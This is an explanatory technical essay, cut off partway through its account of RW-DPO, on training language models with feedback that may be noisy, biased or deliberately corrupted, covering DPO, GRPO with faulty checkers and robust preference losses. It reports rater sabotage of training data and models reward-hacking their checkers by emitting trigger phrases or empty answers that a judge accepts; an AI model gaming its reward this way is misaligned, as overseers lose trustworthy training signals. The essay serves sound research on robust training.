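# Training AI systems on feedback that may be compromised: robust estimation, abstention and escalation

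## How feedback trains a model and how feedback goes bad

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pre-training. The model then writes fluently, but it can repeat a popular misconception as readily as the correct answer, because both occur in the documents. Developers therefore train it further on feedback, meaning any signal that marks some answers as better than others. This feedback comes from people who compare answers, models that score or judge them, and programs that check whether they are right. This family of methods is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

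Some of the feedback is wrong, and the developers often cannot tell which part. The wrong feedback does more or less harm depending on how the developers use it in training.

### From comparisons to a trained model

In the standard method, described in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The form may offer five or eight grades of preference, but before training, developers commonly reduce the response to which answer the rater preferred. That answer only has to be better than the other, so, as Lambert points out, a comparison can be good even when both answers are wrong.

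To turn such choices into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a quality r, and makes the chance that A wins depend on the difference d = r(A) − r(B), the preference margin:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The function σ is the logistic function. At d = 0 the chance is 50%, at d = 1 it is 73%, and at d = 3 it is 95%. Adding ten points to both answers' scores doesn't change these chances. The formula also allows for honest disagreement. At d = 1, 27 raters in 100 should pick the weaker answer, and a model fitted to their votes already accounts for this. Compromised feedback contains error beyond this expected disagreement.

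The formula is a simplification even when every rater is careful. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Lambert's book, lists ways real preferences break the formula's assumptions. Preferences drift during labelling, change with framing, and can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A).

A reward model is a network that learns the scores r from the comparisons. Developers often start from a copy of the language model and add a layer that outputs one number. For each recorded comparison, with winner w and loser l, training reduces the loss −log σ(r(w) − r(l)). A comparison has a weight of 0.12 in the update when the network already scores the winner two points higher, and 0.88 when it scores the winner two points lower. This weighting is sensible if the labels are right, because the network has more to learn from pairs it misjudges. But if the label on an easy pair is flipped, training treats the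 pair as misjudged and, at a two-point gap, gives it about seven times the weight it would have had with the correct label.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, while a penalty of strength β keeps it near its starting point. In the ideal solution, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Training can therefore magnify a scoring mistake. If the reward model overrates one answer by a single point, the odds of that answer against any other are 2.7 times too high with β = 1 and about 148 times too high with β = 0.2. Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution, but they move towards it.

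Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, uses the same ideal solution in reverse. If a score determines the best language model, then a language model implies a score, namely β times the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become since training began. A leftover term depends only on the prompt and cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the implied scores into the Bradley-Terry loss gives an objective that trains the language model on the comparisons directly:

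−log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summarisation and single-turn dialogue. DPO keeps the weighting described above, so a flipped label on an easy pair has just as much influence. It also has no separate scoring model that engineers could test before the language model changes.

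Mathematics and programming allow a third method, reinforcement learning against an automatic checker. The checker compares a final answer with a known solution, or runs code against unit tests, and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) treats this as a variant of RLHF with a binary reward. Checkers also make mistakes, such as rejecting "0.5" because the solution sheet has "1/2", or accepting a faulty program because no test covers the fault. How much a model can learn from a checker depends on the checker's net signal J, the rate at which it accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

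### Three ways to get the same wrong label

Suppose a user asks whether bleach and vinegar together make a good bathroom cleaner. Answer A is a two-sentence warning not to mix them because the mixture gives off toxic chlorine gas. Answer B is four cheerful paragraphs praising the idea. The correct label is "A over B".

- **Random error.** A rater who knows that A is better clicks the wrong button. The slip has nothing to do with the answers and was equally likely on any other pair.
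- **Systematic error.** A rater with forty pairs still to do skims both answers, takes length for thoroughness and picks B. Other hurried raters do the same, here and wherever the worse answer is the longer one.
- **Deliberate corruption.** A rater who wants the finished model to give dangerous advice picks B on every question about household chemicals, and labels everything else honestly.

In each case the dataset gets the same entry, "B over A", so nobody can tell from that one record which case produced it. Telling the cases apart requires a pattern across many records, and a saboteur can plan around the patterns that developers look for.

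*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) represents all such errors by adding a term δ to the quality difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, with a separate value for each comparison. δ is zero for an honest comparison and large enough to outweigh the true difference for a bad one. Random errors make δ nonzero regardless of the answers' content, while a length bias makes δ grow with the extra length of one answer. A saboteur corrupts the comparisons where a nonzero δ does the most harm. A reward model can fit length-biased labels very well by scoring longer answers higher, so a good fit is no evidence that the labels were good.

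Real errors do not always fit neatly into one of these kinds. In one simulation by Bukharin and colleagues, raters comparing a robot's movements err more often when two runs are nearly equal. These errors depend on content, but each does little harm because the run wrongly preferred is only slightly worse. In another simulation, the raters give too much weight to the end of a run, which is a shared bias in the full sense.

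Language-model feedback has biases of this sort too. Lambert names several, including a preference for flattery and long answers and a tendency to judge an answer by its opening. The workshop abstract *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models often put more weight on length or agreement with the user than on factual correctness. It attributes much of the problem to raters who lack the knowledge or time to judge what they see.

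### Counting the damage

The corruption rate ε is the fraction of feedback items that are wrong or replaced. It comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that survive bad data, and in particular from the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Po-Ling Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) writes the model as

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

where F₀ is the distribution of good data and H can be any distribution at all. Each item comes from H with probability ε, whatever the good item in its place would have been.

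Work on RLHF often assumes a stronger opponent. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who inspects the finished dataset of N comparisons and then alters up to εN of them, including both labels and answers. The paper keeps Huber's name for this model, but it is very different from Huber's mixture. If ε = 5% and only five of 100 comparisons concern medicine doses, this attacker can alter all five. Under Huber's mixture, the chance that all five come from H is about three in ten million.

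The corruption budget C is the total number of items altered over a training run of T items. For a finished run, it converts to the corruption rate by ε = C/T, but the two measures have different implications as the run gets longer. A fixed budget of 100 bad labels is 1% of 10,000 comparisons and 0.01% of a million, so more data dilutes the damage. At a fixed rate of 1%, a million comparisons contain 10,000 bad ones, and adding data does not reduce their share. Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true scores when the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This guarantee covers a fixed budget but not a workforce that mislabels a constant share of comparisons.

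A budget also doesn't specify when the bad items arrive. Fifty bad items in a run of 10,000 are half a percent of the total, but if they come first, all the feedback up to that point is bad. When the current model writes the answers that raters judge next, early damage also affects which comparisons appear in later feedback.

### What "graceful" means

Suppose we plot the quality of the finished model against the amount of damage to its feedback. Graceful degradation means that quality falls in proportion to the damage, with no sudden collapse while the damage is small. The curve's height at zero damage is the quality a method reaches on clean feedback. Its slope is the quality lost per unit of additional damage. Its breaking point is the amount of damage beyond which the method gives no useful guarantee or learns the wrong thing. These three measurable properties correspond closely to the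 requirements for a robust method listed in Loh's course as efficiency, stability and breakdown. Huber compared robustness to the soundness of a bridge, where an engineer wants to know how far a small load bends it and how large a load brings it down.

The mean and the median show all three on a small scale. Suppose ten people rate an answer by typing a number into a box, and their honest ratings are 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10. Someone then replaces ratings with 1,000, starting from the lowest.

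| Ratings replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 106.6 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 404.9 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 504.2 | 505 |
| 6 | 603.5 | 1,000 |

The mean and the median agree on these clean ratings, but the mean does better over many samples. For large samples from a bell-shaped distribution, the median needs about 57% more ratings to reach the same precision, so its curve starts lower. Replacing one rating moves the median by half a point and the mean by almost a hundred. If someone had typed a million instead, the mean would have moved a thousand times further. Because one bad rating can move the mean any distance, its breaking point is zero. The median of ten ratings withstands four replacements and fails at the fifth, when one of the two middle values is bad. With six replaced, the median is further from the truth than the mean, so a method that resists a bad minority can track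 a bad majority more closely than an ordinary method does.

Loh's course shows that no estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data can have a breaking point above one half, and that the median reaches this limit. The median's worst error starts to grow faster than the share of bad data, ε, well before then. For bell-shaped data under Huber's model, the worst error is 0.14 standard deviations of the good data at ε = 10%, 0.32 at 20% and 0.97 at 40%. How fast the error grows at low ε is therefore a poor guide to how large it will be at high ε.

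Unlike numbers typed into a box, training feedback has limited values. A comparison is either A or B, and a checker outputs 1 or 0. Had the form capped ratings at 10, one replacement would have moved the mean to 7.6 and the median to 7.5, which are nearly the same. The breaking point that matters in training is the number of replacements needed to reverse the ranking of answers. If a rival answer has an honest rating of 8, the mean under the cap ranks the two answers wrongly after two replacements, while the median ties after two and ranks them wrongly after three. Both fail before reaching the four replacements that the median formally survives.

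Theoretical guarantees also weaken continuously as corruption increases. Mandal and colleagues ask for "graceful scalability amidst increasing corruption levels", and under their strongest assumption about how well the data cover the possible behaviours, the bound on the loss grows almost in proportion to the corruption level ε. Under a weaker assumption, it grows with the square root of ε, so the first 1% of corruption adds as much to the bound as the next three percentage points together. This bound rises most steeply near zero corruption, where a developer with nearly clean data would be.

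### Choosing before the damage is known

The table makes it easy to choose between the mean and the median when ε is known. The designers of a training pipeline have to choose how it will behave before they know ε, and the right choice at ε = 0 differs from the right choice at ε = 10%.

Loh's course gives the standard objections to cleaning the data first and then training normally. Bad items are hard to recognise without an estimate that is already somewhat robust, several bad items together can mask one another, and cleaning removes some good items by mistake. Robust methods can also need the share of bad labels, ε, which is unknown. The algorithm of Mandal and colleagues takes ε as an input and fits the reward model to the share 1 − ε of the comparisons that agree with it best. Setting ε too low leaves bad labels in, while setting it too high discards comparisons from honest raters with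 unusual views. Every safeguard therefore loses some performance on clean feedback, which has to be weighed against the loss it prevents on bad feedback.

Developers can respond to possibly compromised feedback in four ways. They can train as usual, expecting large amounts of ordinary feedback to outweigh the errors in it. They can use robust estimation, which limits how far any minority of labels can move the result. They can abstain, taking a smaller training step or none on feedback they have reason to doubt. Or they can escalate, sending doubtful items to a slower, more expensive reviewer and treating that reviewer's verdict as correct.

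## The case for ordinary training: random errors mostly slow learning

Ordinary training treats every label as correct. There are two arguments for it. The first is that random labeling errors push the model in no consistent direction, so they mostly cancel out and only slow learning. The second is that if the model does find a weakness in its feedback, new feedback on its current answers will expose the weakness and correct it. The first argument is supported by many experiments and, at least for automatic checkers, a mathematical theory, while the second relies more on reasoning.

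### Why random errors cancel

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether a faulty checker changes only how fast a model learns or also the accuracy it finally reaches. They analysed Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training against checkers. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO turns each reward into an "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

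The checker's net signal is J = TPR − FPR. The true positive rate (TPR) is its chance of accepting a correct answer, and the false positive rate (FPR) is its chance of accepting a wrong one. Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative. The theory assumes that the checker's chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct.

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt wrongly. The checker then accepts a share of answers

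q = TPR·(1 − p) + FPR·p = TPR − Jp

and the rewards have standard deviation s = √(q(1 − q)). A correct answer earns TPR on average, so its average advantage is (TPR − q)/s = Jp/s. A wrong answer earns FPR, which gives (FPR − q)/s = −J(1 − p)/s. The gap between them is J/s.

To find how this gap changes p, Rad and colleagues describe the model's choice between a right and a wrong answer by one adjustable number z, with p = σ(z). On average a training step changes z by −η·p(1 − p)·J/s, where η is the learning rate. The factor p(1 − p) is there because a group teaches the model little when nearly all its answers are of one kind. Converting the change in z into a change in p brings in the same factor again:

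dp/dt = −η · (J/s) · p²(1 − p)²

Everything after the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is above zero, wrong answers become steadily rarer. When J is zero, p changes only by chance, depending on which answers the model samples. When J is below zero, wrong answers become more common until nearly all answers are wrong. If the model never answers a prompt correctly, p stays at 1 whatever the checker does, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

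A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. On a prompt that the model gets wrong half the time, q is 0.6, s is about 0.49 and the gap is 1.22. A perfect checker would give a gap of 2, so training moves in the same direction at 61% of its clean speed.

Rad and colleagues say that training with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps. That is a fair guide in the middle of training but too optimistic near the end. As the model improves, a perfect checker's rewards become almost all 1s, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the remaining signal. In the example, false rejections keep the standard deviation s at 0.3 or above, so the signal is magnified much less. The model learns at about half the clean speed when 10% of its answers are wrong and about a fifth when 1% are.

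The equation also leaves out the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. With the penalty, p settles where the pull of the reward balances the pull back to the start, and a weaker signal leaves it at a worse value. If the starting model is wrong half the time and η is ten times the penalty strength β, the equation with the penalty included gives about 7% wrong answers for a perfect checker and about 14% for the checker with J = 0.6. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also derives worse end points under fixed regularisation. The result that random errors only slow learning therefore applies to training with no penalty and no time limit, and real runs usually have a penalty, a time limit or both.

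### The experiment on code

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They treated a test suite's results as the truth and flipped them at random, at fixed rates, before using them as the reward. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with eight answers per problem and no penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

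| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

As J falls to 0, the gain shrinks gradually, staying close to 8 points multiplied by J. The model still learns something from a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs. But the runs stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy ones were still behind, so they show that noise slows learning but not whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

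The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because s differs. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts that the model learns 2.3 times as fast from a checker with only false negatives as from one with only false positives. The checker with only false negatives gives few rewards, but they all go to correct programs, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies them. The equation predicts faster learning from the checker with only false positives late in training, but these models were nowhere near that stage.

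When J is below zero, the equation correctly predicts that the model will get worse but greatly underestimates how fast. At the start, the run with J = −0.1 should have moved at about an eighth of the speed of the better run with J = 0.3. Instead, it lost 12.6 points while that run gained 3.2. Rad and colleagues suggest that the worsening model wrote programs too long for the length limit, which earned no reward even when they were on the right track, so the effective J fell further. Whatever the cause, if a developer's checker is only slightly better than useless, a small drop in its accuracy could make the model get worse quickly.

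### One checker, many prompts

The equation describes a single prompt, and a checker's quality can vary between prompts. Suppose J is 0.6 on 90% of prompts and −0.2 on the other 10%, perhaps because the answer key is often wrong there. The average J is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52, which is well above zero, but the equation predicts that accuracy will fall on the 10% where J is negative. If the model starts at 50% accuracy on every prompt and trains until accuracy stops changing, overall accuracy rises to 90% while accuracy on that 10% falls to zero.

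This treats each prompt as if it had its own model, but all prompts share one network, and what it learns on the good 90% can carry over to the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. That makes J equal to −1 on those questions, +1 on the others and 0.2 on average. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When the rewards were flipped on 50% of the questions, which makes the average J zero, the model learned nothing.

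Accuracy on new questions followed the average J, as a defender of ordinary training would hope. But the bad questions were chosen at random, so they had no subject in common and the network had no easy way to treat them separately. If the bad tenth were all about tax law, the network could learn to be wrong about tax law and right about everything else. Carry-over can also do harm. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Cai and colleagues in which training on uncorrected checker errors cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on a test of science questions from 73.9 to 43.9.

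Models also differ a good deal in how much noise they tolerate. In the experiments of Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, even though the average J was 0.4, well above zero. *Noise-corrected GRPO* used random flips, a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, and Gupta and Joshi put the losses at 0.2 to 30.7 points. The setup may explain part of that, since a short test that restored clipping, the usual cap on how far one update can move the model, raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

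### Wrong answer keys

The sharpest criticism of the idea that errors average out is Zhu and Kang's (2026) *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Earlier researchers had trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong and found that it lost little performance. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. They checked the whole set with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic equivalence checker and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it. The remaining 12,769 problems all had wrong answers that the model itself had produced.

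Trained on this key, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 8.5 and 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than with a correct key. It also received 149% more reward on average than it did with the correct key, because the faulty key rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. Averaged over the tests, the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. Scores did not collapse suddenly, however, and a developer might reasonably accept a loss of 1.5 points if a clean answer key were expensive. The result does refute the stronger claim that such errors do no harm.

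This result does not fit the theory of J neatly either. Every answer in the key was wrong, so J was negative on every prompt and the model should have collapsed. Instead, it finished slightly above its starting point on single attempts, though no higher than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. A model can still learn the expected format from a wrong key, and the equation has no term for that. When the model had several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer than before training.

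The human errors that Zhu and Kang studied did more harm. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

Some of the evidence for robustness may also be specific to Qwen models. Random rewards, with J = 0, should teach a model nothing, yet Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which such rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute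 the gain to clipping, which can amplify behaviors the model already has, or to the model's strength. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so much less is known about how other models tolerate bad rewards.

### When the model finds the checker's mistakes

The table of results on code comes from checkers with fixed error rates. Rad and colleagues note that the rates may drift in practice, in which case the equation would give the direction of learning at each moment, but they did not test this. Drift is a serious concern for the theory because the false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers the model currently writes, and training changes which wrong answers it writes.

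A checker might accept 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers, and every wrong answer that opens with a certain phrase. At first, only 1% of wrong answers have the phrase, so the false positive rate is 10.9% and J is 0.79, which is excellent by the standards of the experiment on code. But wrong answers with the phrase pass more often than correct answers do, so training makes them more common. Once 90% of wrong answers open with the phrase, the false positive rate is 91% and J is −0.01, even though the checker has not changed.

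The theory cannot produce this outcome because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted. In its fuller version, which has several kinds of wrong answer, the wrong answers spread evenly over the kinds while J is positive. A model that exploits its checker instead concentrates on the one kind that earns reward.

Experiments with real and planted weaknesses in feedback show that the damage depends heavily on whether the model finds the weakness. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it did not earn enough reward.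 In work by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted.

Other cases are reassuring. Zhang and colleagues trained a model against programming tests that let some faulty programs through. These undeserved passes inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the share of undeserved passes did not grow over 800 steps. A developer who measures J before training cannot tell from it which kind of case to expect.

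### Whether fresh feedback corrects the rest

Defenders of ordinary training reply that the reward model doesn't have to stay fixed. In RLHF, developers can keep collecting comparisons on the current model's answers. If the model has learned to open with a phrase that the reward model overrates, raters will see it and prefer the other answer, and the updated reward model will stop rewarding the phrase. On this view, the reward model only has to be roughly right about the answers the model will write before the next batch of labels arrives. If the reward model is fragile, people must label more often, which costs more money but isn't dangerous. The defenders expect the expense to stay manageable, because larger models seem to learn more from each label and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix a model that writes nonsense.

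The opposing view is that the problem needs its own research programme. Gleave set one out in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an agenda from the research organisation FAR.AI. Most plans for aligning a powerful model use helper models to train or check it, and a model trained to score well with a helper gets more reward by exploiting the helper's weaknesses. Gleave therefore calls for "fault tolerant" methods that work even when helpers can be fooled, such as isolating the main model from its helpers or using several independent ones. Gleave accepts that correction is relatively easy as long as people are not fooled and respond in time, but worries that the model will exploit the helper faster than they can respond. In Go, an opponent that started from random play learned to beat the superhuman program KataGo decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's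 own training time.

For ordinary RLHF with competent raters, much of this dispute is about how many corrections the reward model needs. Suppose it has 20 independent weaknesses that an answer can combine freely. If one correction per weakness is enough, raters need to catch 20 examples. If the reward model has to see each combination separately, they need to catch about a million. Critics of ordinary training think the real number could be closer to a million, especially when training has to teach a new skill instead of bringing out one the model already has, because teaching a new skill takes far more training steps between human labels. They also fear that a habit of fooling the reward model, once rewarded, may survive correction by becoming harder to spot. Defenders think such temporary rewards for bad behaviour are mostly harmless, and neither side has an experiment that settles the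 point.

The experiments on checkers offer some indirect evidence. Egashira and colleagues let a perfectly reliable checker take over at regular intervals. Gupta and Joshi report that with one reliable step in ten, training was delayed but no longer stalled, while preventing collapse took one in two, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. This is a harsh test of the defenders' argument, because the faulty checker never improved. Li and colleagues retrained their judge on the phrases that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives. A fresh search then found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The defenders can point out that training no longer collapsed, although critics can reply that the judges still had weaknesses.

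One proposal would make correction safer but require more human labels and computing time. Developers would train against the current reward model, collect human labels on the result, then reset the model to its last checkpoint and retrain it with the corrected reward model. The model they keep would not have learned from the faulty rewards that raters caught. The extra labels and computing time would also directly measure the resources lost to a fragile reward model.

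All these forms of correction need a person who can recognise a bad answer. When the work is too complex for raters to judge, more frequent labelling only repeats their mistakes. One critic of ordinary training has suggested that its defenders could reply that a model trained to imitate raters might output "I don't know" in such cases, and also when an answer exploits one of its weaknesses. A more elaborate procedure, such as a debate between two models, would then judge the answer. This works only if the imitating model can detect doubtful answers, and it usually rates answers that exploit its weaknesses as good.

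## The case for estimators that resist bad labels

Robust estimation changes the formula that turns each label into a training update. It works with the labels a developer already has, whereas ordinary training relies on people to notice bad answers and supply new labels. Robust estimation needs no extra reviewers, and it acts on every comparison in the dataset, while reviewers can check only some. Most of these methods add one short calculation per comparison, so they take little computing time.

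Label errors are common enough to justify estimators that resist them. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes one such method, cites studies in which 20% to 40% of preference labels were incorrect or ambiguous, whether people or language models supplied them. Discarding the suspicious comparisons would waste information, because each comparison has only two possible labels, and anyone who knows that a label is wrong also knows the right one.

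### One flip rate for the whole dataset

The simplest correction assumes that every label has the same probability ε of being flipped at random. Let d be the margin by which the model in training favours the labelled winner, and let L(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds a small share of the loss for the opposite label, L(−d). Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), subtracts that share instead and rescales the result.

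The effect is easiest to see in a comparison's pull, which is its weight in the training update. The last column of the table gives the average pull towards the better answer for a pair that no careful rater would dispute, when 10% of its labels are flipped.

| Method | Loss | Pull of one label | Average pull at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | L(d) | σ(−d) | σ(−d) − 0.10 |
| cDPO | (1 − ε)L(d) + εL(−d) | σ(−d) − ε | σ(−d) − 0.18 |
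| rDPO | [(1 − ε)L(d) − εL(−d)] / (1 − 2ε) | σ(−d) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | σ(−d) |

Wrong labels cancel part of the influence of right ones, so rDPO increases every label's influence by exactly enough to replace what is cancelled. On average, it therefore trains as DPO would on clean labels. Ordinary DPO stops when the model gives the better answer a 90% chance of winning, which is too low, and cDPO stops at 82%. But cDPO limits how confident the model can become about any single label, which helps if the network would otherwise memorise the wrong ones.

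For a simplified class of models, and with data that cover the possible answers well, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's error is at most proportional to

1/(1 − 2ε) · √(k/n)

where k is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. The first factor is 1.25 at 10% flips, 2.5 at 30% and 5 at 40%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 50%. Since the error shrinks with the square root of n, a developer with 30% flips needs about six times as many comparisons to get the same bound as with clean labels. This is graceful degradation with a breaking point at one half.

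The proof assumes that the developer knows ε. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Overestimating ε is worse than underestimating it. If the true rate is 10% and the developer sets ε to 20%, the average pull on an undisputed pair becomes σ(−d) + 0.17, so training keeps widening the margin however large it already is. If the developer sets ε to 5%, the pull is only about 0.06 too weak.

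A different loss removes the need for ε. If L(d) + L(−d) is the same for every d, random flips multiply the average loss by 1 − 2ε and add a constant, neither of which moves its minimum. *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori et al., 2026) proves that such losses still rank answers correctly under noisy labels, and that a correct ranking is enough for the model to improve.

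None of these losses can identify the wrong labels. They all treat a careless click on an easy question the same way as an honest vote on a hard one.

### A separate correction for each comparison

The method of Bukharin and colleagues, R3M, fits the separate shifts δ described earlier together with the reward model by minimising

−log σ(d + δ) + λ|δ|

The second term charges λ for each unit of shift. For a given reward model, the best shift is

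δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − d, 0}

Substituting this back into the loss shows that no comparison's pull can exceed λ. A wrong label still pulls the network in the wrong direction, but less strongly than in ordinary training. With λ = 0.3, a label that the network contradicts by two points has a pull of 0.3 instead of 0.88.

R3M's bound on the squared error of the rewards contains a term proportional to the share of bad labels. If raters mislabel a constant share of comparisons, that term does not shrink as more comparisons are collected, so R3M's guarantee does not cover this case.

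Instead of fitting a free shift for every comparison, a method can predict which comparisons raters get wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a flip probability εₓ for each comparison x from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and the model's own scores. Their method, FA-DPO, minimises

−log[(1 − εₓ)σ(d) + εₓσ(−d)]

A comparison has no effect on the estimate when its flip probability εₓ is 0.5, and above 0.5 it shifts the estimate towards the answer the rater rejected. Because the flip model's features do not record which answer the rater chose, the model can learn that raters err more often when answers differ greatly in length, but not that they favour the longer one.

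In a test on Pythia-1B, a small open model, Xu and colleagues made the label flips depend on features of the comparisons. Flipping 10% of the labels in the HH_Golden dataset cut DPO's win rate against its starting model from 87% to 34%, while FA-DPO's stayed at 89%. With 40% flipped, the win rates were 27% for DPO, 54% for rDPO and 79% for FA-DPO. The test suited FA-DPO because the flips came from the same type of formula that it fits, although Xu and colleagues let it use only the length features. Their guarantee also assumes that the flip model is accurate, so it doesn't cover a developer whose raters err for reasons outside the feature list.

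Other methods use the model's predictions as evidence about each label. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct and weights the label accordingly. Its guarantee assumes perfect calibration, meaning the model's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further by allowing three possibilities for each comparison: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the answers are too close to call. They standardise the margin d by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their spread, which gives z. Three shares that sum to one then follow from z:

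q(right) ∝ e^(z/τ₁), q(reversed) ∝ e^(−z/τ₁), q(tie) ∝ e^(−|z|/τ₂)

The constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how quickly the shares respond to z, and each share has a fixed starting weight. The loss uses the shares to weight L(d), L(−d) and a term that discourages large margins. Training begins with ordinary DPO and adds the correction later, mainly for comparisons where one share clearly dominates.

Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same data. The next best method, rDPO, won 55.5%. Cho and colleagues also tested PLC-DPO with parts removed. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its average win rate over four benchmarks fell from 59.0% to 51.6% without the option to reverse labels, and to 48.9% without the cautious start and the confidence requirement.

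The cautious start matters because the method can reinforce its own mistakes. If an early error makes the model favour the wrong answer, the correct label looks reversed, and training then strengthens the error. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may mislead when the model and its starting version share a systematic error, and they offer no theoretical guarantee.

### RW-DPO, step by step

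Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published a method in October 2026 that leaves most labels untouched and corrects only those the model contradicts. RW-DPO gives each comparison a reliability weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the label passes on the true preference and not its opposite. The probability of the recorded label is then

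w·σ(d) + (1 − w)·σ(−d)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the probability is one half whatever the model does, so the comparison has no effect on training. At w = 0 the model trains as if the rater had picked the other answer.

With one free weight per comparison, the method could explain away any label. Reversing the model's whole ranking and setting every weight to 0 would even fit the data exactly as well as trusting every label. Luo and colleagues therefore charge a penalty for distrust. With u = −log w, the penalty is

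λu − u²/(2a) while u ≤ aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

Fully trusting a label incurs no penalty. The first small reduction in w adds a penalty of λ per unit of u, which is too large to justify if the model only mildly disagrees with the label. Further reductions add progressively less, and the added penalty reaches zero at a saturation weight of e^(−aλ). The total penalty for a complete reversal is therefore finite, and strong evidence can justify it.

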